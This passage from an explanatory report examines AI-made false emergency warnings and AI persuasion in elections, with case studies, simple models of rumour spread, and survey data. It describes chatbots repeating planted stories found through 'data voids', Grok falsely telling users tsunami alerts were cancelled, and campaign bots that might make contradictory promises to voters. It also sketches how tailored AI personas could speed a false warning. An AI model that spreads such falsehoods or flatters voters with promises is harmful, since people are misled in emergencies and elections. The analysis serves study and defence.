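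Hundreds of thousands of people fled Kharkiv in 2022, when Russian forces came much closer to the city than they did in 2024. Officials and experts told Reuters that disinformation contributed to the panic in 2022. But Ukrainian officials counted twice as much disinformation aimed at the city in 2024, when hardly anyone left. The number of false messages is therefore a poor guide to how many people will flee. By 2024 residents had grown used to attacks and become more suspicious of what they read, and those most willing to leave had probably already gone.

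### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it after mistaking an exercise for a real attack. AI was not involved, but the alert came through the real warning system, so a forgery could hardly have been more convincing.

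Even so, most people who answered a survey about it had not sought shelter immediately. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that they first looked for more information and checked what others were doing, which disaster researchers call "social milling". The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent everyone in Hawaii. But University of Delaware researchers also found far less panic than they had expected, according to the Associated Press (2018). Many people did not know where a shelter was, so doubt about the warning does not explain all of the delay.

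*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 14,530 Twitter posts from that morning. Before the official correction, users were frightened and shared the alert, but they also tried to verify it, for instance by asking why the news wasn't covering it.

People's attempts to check the alert also did some harm. The state's agency took 13 minutes to deny the alert on social media and 38 minutes to correct it through the warning system. The delay was partly due to calls from the public, which had overwhelmed the agency's phone lines, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. Many calls to 911 also failed to connect. A false warning can therefore keep people in real emergencies from getting help, even if nobody leaves home.

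### Rumours that emptied shops

In Metro Cebu in the Philippines, thousands of people rushed to buy emergency supplies in 2026 after false reports of six months of power cuts. Some spent more than 10,000 pesos on generators, power banks and solar panels. The electricity companies denied the reports and suspected that some came from people with something to sell. SunStar's *False alarms and panic buying* blames AI in its headline, but the article says only that people now use AI to make some fake news look like journalism. It gives no evidence that AI produced these reports.

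In November 2026, TikTok videos predicted a 90-day blackout across the United States starting on the 17th and told viewers to stockpile food, water and medicine. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, describes how the rumours drew on real events, including a nationwide grounding of flights, failures at Microsoft and several banks, and a routine test of the emergency alert system. One widely shared video altered footage of President Trump so that he seemed to announce the blackout, and the account that shared it was also promoting cryptocurrency. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski warned against treating viral posts as proof of belief, because the average conspiracy theory "dies on the vine". Watford doesn't say whether the footage was altered with AI, or how many people bought supplies.

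Panic buying can make a false warning of a shortage partly true. If enough people buy bottled water because they expect a shortage, shops start to run out, and even someone who never believed the rumour has a good reason to buy the last few bottles. Flight can spread in a similar way, because people who see a packed station may wonder what the travellers know and leave too.

### False warnings that AI did produce

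After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture on social media appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains there for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the stoppage affected 32 services. The Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025), an answer to parliament, confirmed that AI had generated the image and said Network Rail had treated it like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call.

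A railway company may be easier to disrupt this way than a crowd. It has to inspect a bridge even if it strongly suspects a hoax, because a mistake could kill hundreds of people. The picture therefore only had to worry the few people responsible for the trains, even if it convinced none of Lancaster's residents.

A man in Shenzhen, China, used AI to alter official typhoon notices and posted them to attract views, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). The state-run newspaper says the posts affected relief work but doesn't explain how. Another user generated false notices about closed schools and businesses during a flood. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a wave of AI-made videos in September 2026 that warned of severe storms in individual American states. Most people behind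 such warnings probably want attention or money, like the makers of fake protest videos.

Governments take the possibility of flight seriously. In *Scenario Narrative 3*, a fictional exercise from CISA, the American agency that protects infrastructure, a real bomb explodes in Denver, and deepfake videos of radiation victims then cause gridlock as people try to leave. The exercise is not evidence that this would happen, and even in the scenario the videos cause flight only after a real explosion.

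### How a rumour spreads

Suppose that each person who receives a warning passes it on to R new people on average. If 10,000 people receive the first message, the next round reaches 10,000 × R, the one after that 10,000 × R², and so on. When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total comes to about:

total reach = first audience ÷ (1 − R)

The warning eventually reaches 25,000 people if R = 0.6 and 100,000 if R = 0.9. If R is above 1, each round reaches more people than the last until the rumour runs out of new people or they lose interest.

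R depends on how many people each recipient could tell and how likely the recipient is to tell each of them. Someone with six suitable contacts who tells each of them with a probability of 10% has an R of 0.6. Raising that probability to 15% gives an R of 0.9 and makes the total reach four times as large, whereas doubling the first audience only doubles it. Close to R = 1, tiny differences determine whether a rumour dies out or spreads far enough to fill a railway station, so even the person who started it can't predict the result.

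Reach is also not the same as flight. If 2% of the 100,000 people leave home, the rumour moves 2,000 people.

AI could raise R by adding local detail. Tailoring adds little to a political argument, but a flood warning is useless to readers unless it concerns their own neighbourhood. A language model can write a version for each district in the local language, with local street names. It could also get these details wrong, and residents would notice at once.

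A swarm of personas could supply apparent witnesses, such as a pensioner who smells gas and a driver who has seen the police close a road. This is synthetic consensus again, but it has to be believed for only an hour. When someone asks whether the warning is real, a supposed neighbour could reply within seconds, while the emergency agency is still trying to find out. That would interfere with the checking that kept most people in Hawaii calm. Nobody has measured how much any of these techniques would raise R.

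### What a correction can do

A correction lowers R because people who have seen it stop sharing the rumour. How much it helps depends on when it arrives. Suppose R is 0.9, each round takes ten minutes, and a correction then cuts R to 0.6:

| Correction arrives | People already reached | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| **After 10 minutes** | 19,000 | 32,500 |
| **After 40 minutes** | About 41,000 | About 51,000 |
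| **Never** | – | 100,000 |

Beaty (2025) notes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* that viral social media posts can get half their engagement in under two hours, and that crowd-sourced corrections often arrive after the peak. He also cites a 2018 MIT study in which false news on Twitter was 70% more likely to be shared than true news. However, that study covered news in general, and people may be more careful with a warning about their own street.

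Corrections can also spread from person to person. In the Hawaii survey, 16% of respondents said they had shared a post by Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard, who quickly announced that the alert was a mistake.

The Indian government tried to lower R directly in 2012. For 15 days, nobody could send more than five text messages at once, according to Odisha TV's *Northeast imbroglio*. A determined person could still have reached fifty contacts in ten batches, but most people probably wouldn't have bothered. The flight soon ended, but by then state governments had also deployed security forces and set up helplines, and Eid had passed without the predicted massacre. It's therefore impossible to say how much the limit contributed.

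### Simulated attacks on London and Chicago

Two simulations suggest that false messages could disrupt a whole city. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (2019), Raman, AlShebli and colleagues showed 5,124 people a message offering half-price electricity in the evening. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to shift their electricity use and to forward the message. The team converted these ratings into probabilities, so a 7 became 70%, and applied them to simulated networks of a million people.

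When the message first went to 200,000 people, between 11.7% and 23.7% of the network acted on it in time, even if each round of forwarding took three hours. The team then simulated what such a surge in demand would do to London's power grid. With faster forwarding, the blackout affected between 7.3% and 100% of residents, depending on how people shared the message. The layout of London's local power lines is not public, so the team assumed they follow the roads.

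Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, combined a survey with a simulation of traffic in Chicago. They showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident and asked how likely they were to take another route and to forward the message. About 89% rated their likelihood of changing route at 6 or more, and 55% gave such a rating for forwarding the message. In the simulation, if half of all drivers avoided the places named in false reports, about 9% had longer journeys and 7% had shorter ones. The number of journeys delayed by at least an hour rose from about 1,100 when a quarter of drivers complied to 29,300 when three quarters did.

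The result therefore depends mostly on compliance, the least certain number. Both teams asked people what they would do but did not observe what they did, and Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ. People can give a high rating in a paid survey without having to act on it. Overstated answers distort the London simulation twice, because the team used them to estimate both how many people would act and how many would forward the message.

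Both simulations also leave out official denials. The electricity company in London would have had several hours to tell its customers that the discount was fake. In Chicago, the simulated drivers kept avoiding the supposed accidents for 24 hours, although a real driver could check a live map or see that the road was clear. The simulations are reasonable evidence that a city would be vulnerable if enough people complied at the same time, but poor evidence that enough people would. Neither simulation concerns flight, which can leave a family without income or in danger, whereas a detour delays a driver by a few minutes.

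### What people do when they are warned

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, concluded from decades of fieldwork that panic in disasters is rare. Most people look for their families, help their neighbours and try to find out what is happening. Panic can occur when people think they are in immediate danger and their last way out is closing, as in a burning nightclub.

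People also tend to interpret a warning together before they act on it, according to earlier research reviewed in *What it Takes to Get Passed On*, a study of messages sent after the Boston Marathon bombing. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* found that when Typhoon Ragasa approached China, social media users mainly asked when it would arrive, how strong it would be and whether they would have to work.

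Emergency managers usually have more trouble getting people to leave than stopping them. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered everyone out of the city, but roughly 100,000 people stayed, many because they had no car. That was a genuine order from a known official, backed by television pictures of the approaching hurricane, so a message from an invented neighbour will usually get fewer people to leave. The calls for Iranians to free the inmates of Evin Prison had the same weakness, because they also came from strangers.

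But people sometimes flee dangers that don't exist. In August 1955, a flood had just begun to recede from Port Jervis, a small city in New York State, when a false report spread in the middle of the night that an upstream dam had broken. About a quarter of the inhabitants fled within an hour. Many residents had already suspected that the dam was weak, and similar rumours had circulated for days. *The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community* (1958) describes an investigation by psychologists who arrived the following week.

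The people who fled Port Jervis may have been acting sensibly rather than panicking. A wall of water would have left them no time to check, and driving uphill for a night was only a minor inconvenience. Someone spreading a false warning with AI would most likely exploit this kind of situation, because people check a warning only if they think they have time.

Distrust of the authorities makes unnecessary flight more likely. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, after two days of conflicting statements from officials and the plant's owner. *Rumors during a natural disaster may facilitate greater evacuation*, by Cabello, describes more recent research into towns that a disaster left largely undamaged. Many more people evacuated where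 trust in government was low and social ties were strong, apparently because rumours spread through those ties during power cuts.

The rumours in Port Jervis and Bangalore each followed a real disaster or real killings, fitted what people already feared, and concerned something they could not quickly check. Leaving was also fairly easy. AI can't create most of these conditions, but an operator could wait for a disaster that does. A false warning is therefore most likely to succeed in a town that has just been hit by a flood, bombing or riots, where the phones work badly and few people believe the government. Even there, a rumour spread without AI might work just as well.

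### When the next warning is real

A false warning that nobody obeys can still lead to deaths if it makes people ignore a real one later. After Hawaii's false missile alert, some survey respondents said they no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies. Murthy and colleagues found that mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme on Twitter only after the correction, when people learned that the state had sent the alert by mistake.

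Researchers disagree about how much false alarms weaken trust in warnings. Sarah DeYoung, who led the Hawaii survey, says they generally don't make people disregard later warnings. Her respondents expected to trust a tsunami warning more than another missile warning. But *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* cites research in which frequent false alarms led to warning fatigue and reduced the government's credibility.

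The frequency of false alarms could explain the difference. People may forgive a single mistake if the authorities explain it, but not a long series. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The study was observational, but it is the strongest evidence that false alarms are dangerous because it measured deaths instead of stated trust.

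AI makes false warnings easy enough to produce that they could become frequent. Suppose a town gets two genuine flood warnings a year, and AI-made videos add 18 false ones. For a resident who can't tell them apart, each warning has only a one in ten chance of being real. Few people will evacuate 20 times a year, even when the flood they are warned about could kill them.

This research mostly concerns mistakes by real authorities, and forgeries may work differently. The emergency service could keep its reputation if residents blame the forger, but they may stop trusting any message with its logo if they conclude that anyone can copy it. In Kharkiv, suspicion seems to have helped people resist forged evacuation notices, but it could also make them slower to obey a genuine one.

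During a real emergency, false reassurance is probably more dangerous than a false alarm. In July 2025, after a powerful earthquake off Russia's coast, authorities around the Pacific issued tsunami alerts. Beaty reports that AI-generated videos of giant waves soon gathered millions of views, and that the chatbot Grok wrongly told users the alerts had been cancelled. The exaggerated videos might have encouraged some people to move to higher ground, but Grok's answer gave people a reason to stay where they were. Staying takes no effort, and many people are already reluctant to leave. Grok made this mistake without any hostile operator, when people tried to check the alerts, as disaster researchers expect them to do.

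Distrust can keep doing harm after the danger has passed. After the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, rumours spread that the federal emergency agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which gave survivors who believed them a reason not to ask for help. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that the rumours revived painful memories of colonisation among Indigenous residents.

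In the *World Disasters Report 2026*, published by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), two staff members of the digital rights group Access Now describe the 2023 floods in Libya. They write that false information damaged trust in the response and delayed aid, and that people died as a result. They also blame internet shutdowns and broken connections, and the effects are hard to separate. People who lost their connection could not check rumours they had already heard or receive corrections.

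## Can AI persuasion decide an election?

Some elections are so close that many small influences could have changed the winner. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Whether AI could decide an election therefore depends on both the margin and how persuasive the AI is.

### How many votes a chatbot could move

Suppose 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, and 3% of those switch from one leading candidate to the other. That moves 0.15% of all votes. Because each switch counts twice in the margin, the lead changes by 0.3 percentage points. In general:

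change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × share of those who switch × share of switches that last

With 10 million voters, that means 500,000 conversations, 15,000 switches and a 30,000-vote change in the margin. The 3% switching rate is slightly higher than Lin and colleagues found in the United States and lower than they found in Canada and Poland. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

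| Scenario | Change in margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **5% reached, 3% switch, all switches last** | 0.30 |
| **20% reached** | 1.20 |
| **0.9% reached, the response rate of one Meta advertisement** | 0.05 |
| **Only a third of switches last until polling day** | 0.10 |
| **The opponent's chatbot wins back two thirds as many voters** | 0.10 |
| **Switches fade and the opponent has a chatbot** | 0.03 |

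Exposure makes the largest difference, as in most kinds of persuasion. A campaign could reduce how much the effect fades by talking to people in the last few days before the vote, but its opponent could do the same.

Some real margins have been small enough:

| Vote | Winning margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **US president, Florida, 2000** | 0.01 |
| **US president, Georgia, 2020** | 0.24 |
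| **US president, Arizona, 2020** | 0.31 |
| **Moldova's referendum on joining the EU, 2024** | 0.7 |
| **Polish president, second round, 2025** | 1.8 |

A change of 0.3 points would have reversed the results in Florida and Georgia but fallen just short in Arizona. Joe Biden would still have become president without Georgia, so an operator would have needed to flip several close states at once.

Control of a parliament can depend on even fewer votes. In 2024 the Republicans won their three closest seats in the House of Representatives by a total of about 7,300 votes, and would have lost their majority without those seats. About 3,700 voters switching sides, divided correctly among the three districts, would have been enough. If 3% of conversations switched a vote, that would take about 122,000 conversations, or roughly one with every tenth voter in those districts. But nobody knew beforehand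 which three districts would matter, and an operator who spread the same number of conversations across forty competitive seats would probably have changed none of the results.

### Why points on a scale are not votes

These calculations count people who switch their vote, but many experiments report average movement on a scale. Someone who moves along the scale changes their vote only if they cross the middle. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters an average of 3.9 points towards her, but that does not mean 3.9% of them switched to her.

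A change in someone's stated preference also may not affect the election result. Some people who tell a researcher they now prefer Harris will not vote, and others live in states she will win or lose easily. Some were undecided and might have chosen her anyway.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had trailed badly in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Intelligence documents that the president had declassified described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active in the last two weeks of the campaign. They also described payments to influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

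None of this required a chatbot, since networks of accounts and paid influencers are older methods. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, but it predicts what people will watch and can't argue with them. Language models may have helped write some of the posts, but there is no public evidence that the models were important.

It is also unclear how many votes the TikTok campaign won. Georgescu finished about 3.8 points ahead of the candidate in third place, so the campaign would have had to win him roughly 350,000 votes to explain why he reached the runoff. Many Romanians were angry about prices and tired of the established parties, which could also explain some of his support. Russia may not have been behind everything, either. The investigative site Snoop later reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its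 own candidate.

The authorities excluded Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won it. The effect of the court's decision on the outcome is therefore much more certain than the effect of the videos. The decision may have been justified, since hidden funding is a serious offence, but it also gave Georgescu's supporters a reason to believe the state had taken their vote away.

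### Moldova in 2025

AI played a documented part in Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election, which decided whether a pro-European party kept its majority. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled accounts that had used Claude to produce articles for Russian state media, some of which amplified invented claims about President Maia Sandu. An undercover BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that paid Moldovans to post propaganda and taught them to write it with ChatGPT.

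The governing party won about 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. It would have lost its majority with five fewer seats, which correspond to four to five points of the vote. Conversations that persuade 3% of people could not move that many votes, even if an operator talked to every voter in the country.

Moldova's referendum on EU membership a year earlier was much closer, with "yes" winning by about 10,600 votes. Police said a network linked to Russia had sent money to more than 130,000 people. If they were right, Russia spent heavily on buying votes and still narrowly lost. AI text was a cheap addition to these efforts, and nobody has shown that it changed either result.

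### The Talarico video

Consider a hypothetical Senate race. The day after early voting begins, an account on X posts two AI-generated videos in which a young man falsely accuses one of the candidates of a serious crime years earlier.

Talarico did teach at that school, and the account used the name of one of his former pupils. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the former pupil, reached by phone the next day, called the video "very bad AI" and said that Talarico had been a great teacher who never behaved improperly. He thought somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook page. A detection program rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated.

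The account was only about a month old. *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) reports that about 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, and then larger political accounts shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers. As in earlier operations, the story spread mainly through popular accounts.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre on foreign influence, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people saw the video within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had used almost the same story in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president and another former teacher.

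On the morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. The chatbots Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini repeated the invented story. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, which cited pages that did not mention the story. A correct answer would have been that somebody had made the accusation in a video that was probably fake. The previous month, Microsoft and Google had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

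NewsGuard's test showed how these tools would answer, but not how many voters asked them. Only Google and Microsoft could know that, and neither replied to NewsGuard.

Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat whom Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The video may still have lost him votes, but a rough calculation suggests a limit on how many. If all 850,000 viewers were Texas voters and 3% of them switched to his opponent, Ken Paxton, the margin would change by 0.6 points in an electorate of 8.4 million, the number who voted in the state's 2018 Senate race. The Democrat lost the 2018 race by 2.6 points (Radcliffe, 2026, *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*). To shift the margin by that much, the video would have had to convert about one viewer in eight, and many viewers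 must have lived elsewhere or already opposed Talarico. However, an accusation of child abuse could persuade more people than a policy argument does.

The video was also a tiny part of the campaign against him. Sellers reports that Elon Musk put nearly $190 million into the race. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes a conservative American group's AI-generated advertisements, which distorted what Talarico had said. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million by October. Most of the AI content American voters saw in 2026 probably came from other Americans, who had far more money to spend on showing it.

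### How planted stories get into chatbot answers

A chatbot can learn a false story during training, but it usually finds false stories about recent events through a web search. An operator publishes the story on social media or on websites made to look like local newspapers. When a voter asks a related question, the chatbot searches the web and summarises what it finds in its own words. The voter reads a calm paragraph from a familiar product and may never see the anonymous account that the story came from.

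This works best when hardly anyone else has written about the subject, which researchers call a data void. Ten planted pages will probably make little difference if a hundred newspapers have covered an event, but they may be all there is about an accusation made six hours ago. Drozdiak notes that many news organisations also block AI companies from copying their websites, which leaves propaganda with less competition.

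Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) describes an early test of the method, in which NewsGuard asked ten chatbots 57 questions about invented stories. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 32% of the time and often cited fake local news sites. Drozdiak reports a July 2026 test in which AI tools cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about 17%. The two tests used different questions, so the lower rate does not prove that chatbots have improved. Both used questions about known falsehoods, which ordinary users rarely ask.

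Other tests were more reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots were asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had in fact shelled it in June, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots were generally better than search engines at not spreading such falsehoods, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

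Timing probably explains much of the difference from the Talarico case. By late August, journalists had been writing about the monastery for weeks, but NewsGuard asked about Talarico within a day. Chatbots are therefore most likely to fail on a new accusation just before an election, when voters have little time to learn that it is false.

It is often hard to tell whether an operator meant to influence chatbots. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from them without trying to. The group wanted people to see the video, and the chatbots found the posts it had written for people.

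### How campaigns try to shape the answers

Candidates now openly try to change chatbots' answers about them. Xinhua describes CampSight, a service from the left-wing group Run for Something that monitors these answers and recommends ways to influence them. On the right, Eric Wilson, director of the Center for Campaign Innovation, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." His group has studied which sources language models cite most.

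These campaigns rely on the same weakness as the planted stories, putting material where a chatbot will find it. A candidate for a county council can legitimately publish a clear page about her plans for the local roads, but it would be deceptive for her campaign to invent a newspaper to praise them. Either tactic could have a large effect, since the candidate's own website may be the only source on a race that no journalist covers. An opponent who hasn't thought about chatbots may hardly appear in their answers.

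### Who asks a chatbot how to vote

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% had used one for information about the midterms. Of that 8%, 76% had looked up candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote, according to *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the survey.

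The 71%, who make up nearly 6% of all adults, matter for cases like the Talarico video because they turn to a chatbot when they already suspect that a claim might be false. If the chatbot confirms a false claim, it removes the doubt that would have protected them from believing it.

The people who wanted help with their decision make up about 3.2% of adults. If all of them voted and used chatbots that favoured the same candidate, and one in ten switched as a result, the margin would change by 0.64 points. That is about twice the change in the first example, from fewer people. But several companies share these users, and no evidence suggests that any of them favoured a candidate in this way. A company that did so would reach people who had asked its chatbot for help with their decision, without buying advertisements.

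Other surveys suggest that more people encounter AI during a campaign than the 8% Pew found. Xinhua cites a poll by a foundation of American political consultants in which one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race. Twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. People may not follow through on such plans, and they may not think of a search summary as a chatbot. Only 1% called AI their most credible source.

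*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers held just before the vote. Jonathan Nagler of New York University had found that in two collections of conversations, one from Grok and one from ChatGPT, between 5% and 18% of the questions were political. That is a much larger share than in most counts of conversations with Claude, though definitions vary. Most people wanted facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked whom to vote for.

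Chatbots can influence voters by what they leave out. Lee reports that the nonprofit States United found no factual errors in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in 2026, but that when asked about candidates for governor, ChatGPT failed to list them in 88.9% of its answers. Incomplete answers probably harm little-known candidates most, because voters are unlikely to search for someone they have never heard of.

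### When a campaign runs the chatbot

Campaigns can also use AI to talk to voters in the campaign's own name. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, opposes new data centres and describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". His campaign still used AI to text voters, because he wanted more of them to feel that somebody was listening. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign loads a language model with approved material and tells it how to engage people. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

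NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that companies train to sound like the candidate. Campaigns use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages. Some people in the texting industry expect this to transform campaigning, while others consider political texts an annoyance that AI won't fix.

Finding people who reply costs more than the computing, which was about five cents per conversation in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Suppose a campaign pays three cents to text each of a million voters, and 2% of them answer. It would spend $30,000 on the first messages and $1,000 on computing, or about $1.55 per conversation. If 3% of the 20,000 people who answered switched to its candidate, the campaign would gain 600 votes. That could decide a state legislative seat, but hardly ever a Senate race. The campaign would need a control group to know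 whether the conversations won any votes, because the number of conversations only measures activity.

*Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) also warns that the AI might give voters false information or make promises the campaign may not endorse. If a voter asks whether the candidate will keep the local hospital open, a model instructed to be warm and reassuring might say yes. It could tell a neighbour who complains about taxes that the candidate will cut spending on hospitals. A journalist would notice if a candidate made both promises at a public meeting, but these conversations are private. The campaign keeps transcripts but may not read thousands of them a day.

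AI companies restrict some political uses of their models, with limited success. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that 39 candidates for Congress had declared payments for OpenAI subscriptions. A subscription alone doesn't prove that a campaign broke the rules, since staff may use it to write press releases or plan schedules.

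### False voting information and lower turnout

An operator could swing an election without changing anyone's preference by keeping the other side's supporters at home. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording, which cost very little to make. Biden won the primary easily.

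If 25,000 people received such a call and 2% obeyed, the margin would change by 500 votes, half as much as if those 500 people had switched sides. But a false date or polling place can work even on an opponent's most loyal supporters, whom no argument would convert.

Chatbots sometimes give false voting information without anyone planting it. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton found answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Lee reports that in Pew's survey, 40% of those who used chatbots for election information had asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. That is 3.2% of adults, or between eight and nine million people. If each of them asked one question and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, roughly 400,000 to 700,000 people would have got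 a wrong answer.

Few of them would have lost their vote. Many errors are harmless, and most people also receive official letters or hear the correct date from friends. Random mistakes would also affect both parties. But if answers in Spanish are worse, the mistakes will affect Spanish-speaking citizens more, which is unfair even if it changes no election result.

### Doubt about the result

A campaign to undermine trust in an election can work even when the race isn't close. It can begin after the votes are counted, and it is likely to find a receptive audience among the losing side's supporters, some of whom already suspect fraud.

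AI makes fake evidence easy to produce. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic on tests in which several chatbots created realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, as well as forged government documents and fake videos of officials. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests by the Brennan Center, an American institute that studies voting, in which chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Someone who uploads a fake picture of votes being stolen may therefore not learn from the chatbot that it is fake.

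Foreign operators have tried to exploit such doubts. Drozdiak's sources, who know the American intelligence, said Iran was trying to undermine faith in the whole electoral system, while Russia attacked individual politicians and China focused on certain races. They had seen no evidence of attempts to interfere with vote counting. A made-up story about a hacked count could still do damage, because most citizens can't check the count themselves.

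But Americans can come to distrust their elections without foreigners or AI. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said that the president and his administration had themselves repeated many falsehoods about elections. The administration has also cut support for election security, and many local officials no longer trust the federal government enough to accept its help. A president's claim reaches almost everyone and carries the authority of his office, unlike a fake picture from an unknown account.

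Inaccurate polls could add to the suspicion. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and surveys of simulated people among the problems pollsters faced. If a poll based on bad data shows a candidate five points ahead and she loses by two, her supporters may conclude that someone tampered with the votes.

### Small effects or invisible ones?

The record so far suggests that AI has had little effect on elections. Most foreign operations reached few people, Talarico won, and the best evidence from Romania and Moldova points to influencers, money and local anger. A month after the midterms, nobody had published an estimate of how many votes AI had changed. In its review after polling day, Anthropic counted how often people talked to Claude about the election, but didn't measure whether doing so changed their choice.

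The lack of an estimate is only weak evidence that the effect is small, because a small effect would be extremely hard to detect. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people measures a candidate's lead to within about six points either way. To measure it to within 0.3 points, a pollster would need about 430,000 respondents, all of them honest and properly chosen. Even then, the poll would show only that the lead had changed, which a speech or a scandal in the same week could also explain. Drozdiak adds that some operations do not target a particular race. If Russian posts slowly reduce support for Ukraine, the effect may appear years later in the policies of both parties.

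The two views are compatible because the evidence against a shift of ten points is strong, while the evidence against one of 0.3 points is very weak. In a race as close as Georgia's in 2020, an AI campaign could therefore have changed the winner without anyone being able to prove it. Many other things could also have changed the winner. In Florida in 2000, a confusing ballot paper in one county, which nobody had designed to help Bush, probably cost Al Gore more than 2,000 votes, about four times Bush's margin.

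Campaigns that use AI openly could measure their effect much better. They could choose at random which voters receive the texts, then check the public records of who voted. This would show the effect on turnout but not on vote choice, because the ballot is secret. To estimate the effect on vote choice, a campaign could randomise whole precincts and compare the results, but it would need a great many precincts to detect a shift of a fraction of a percentage point.

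## What reduces the danger?

The earliest chance to stop a persuasive message is when someone asks a model to write it. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tested how often models refuse to argue for something harmful.

### Teaching models to refuse

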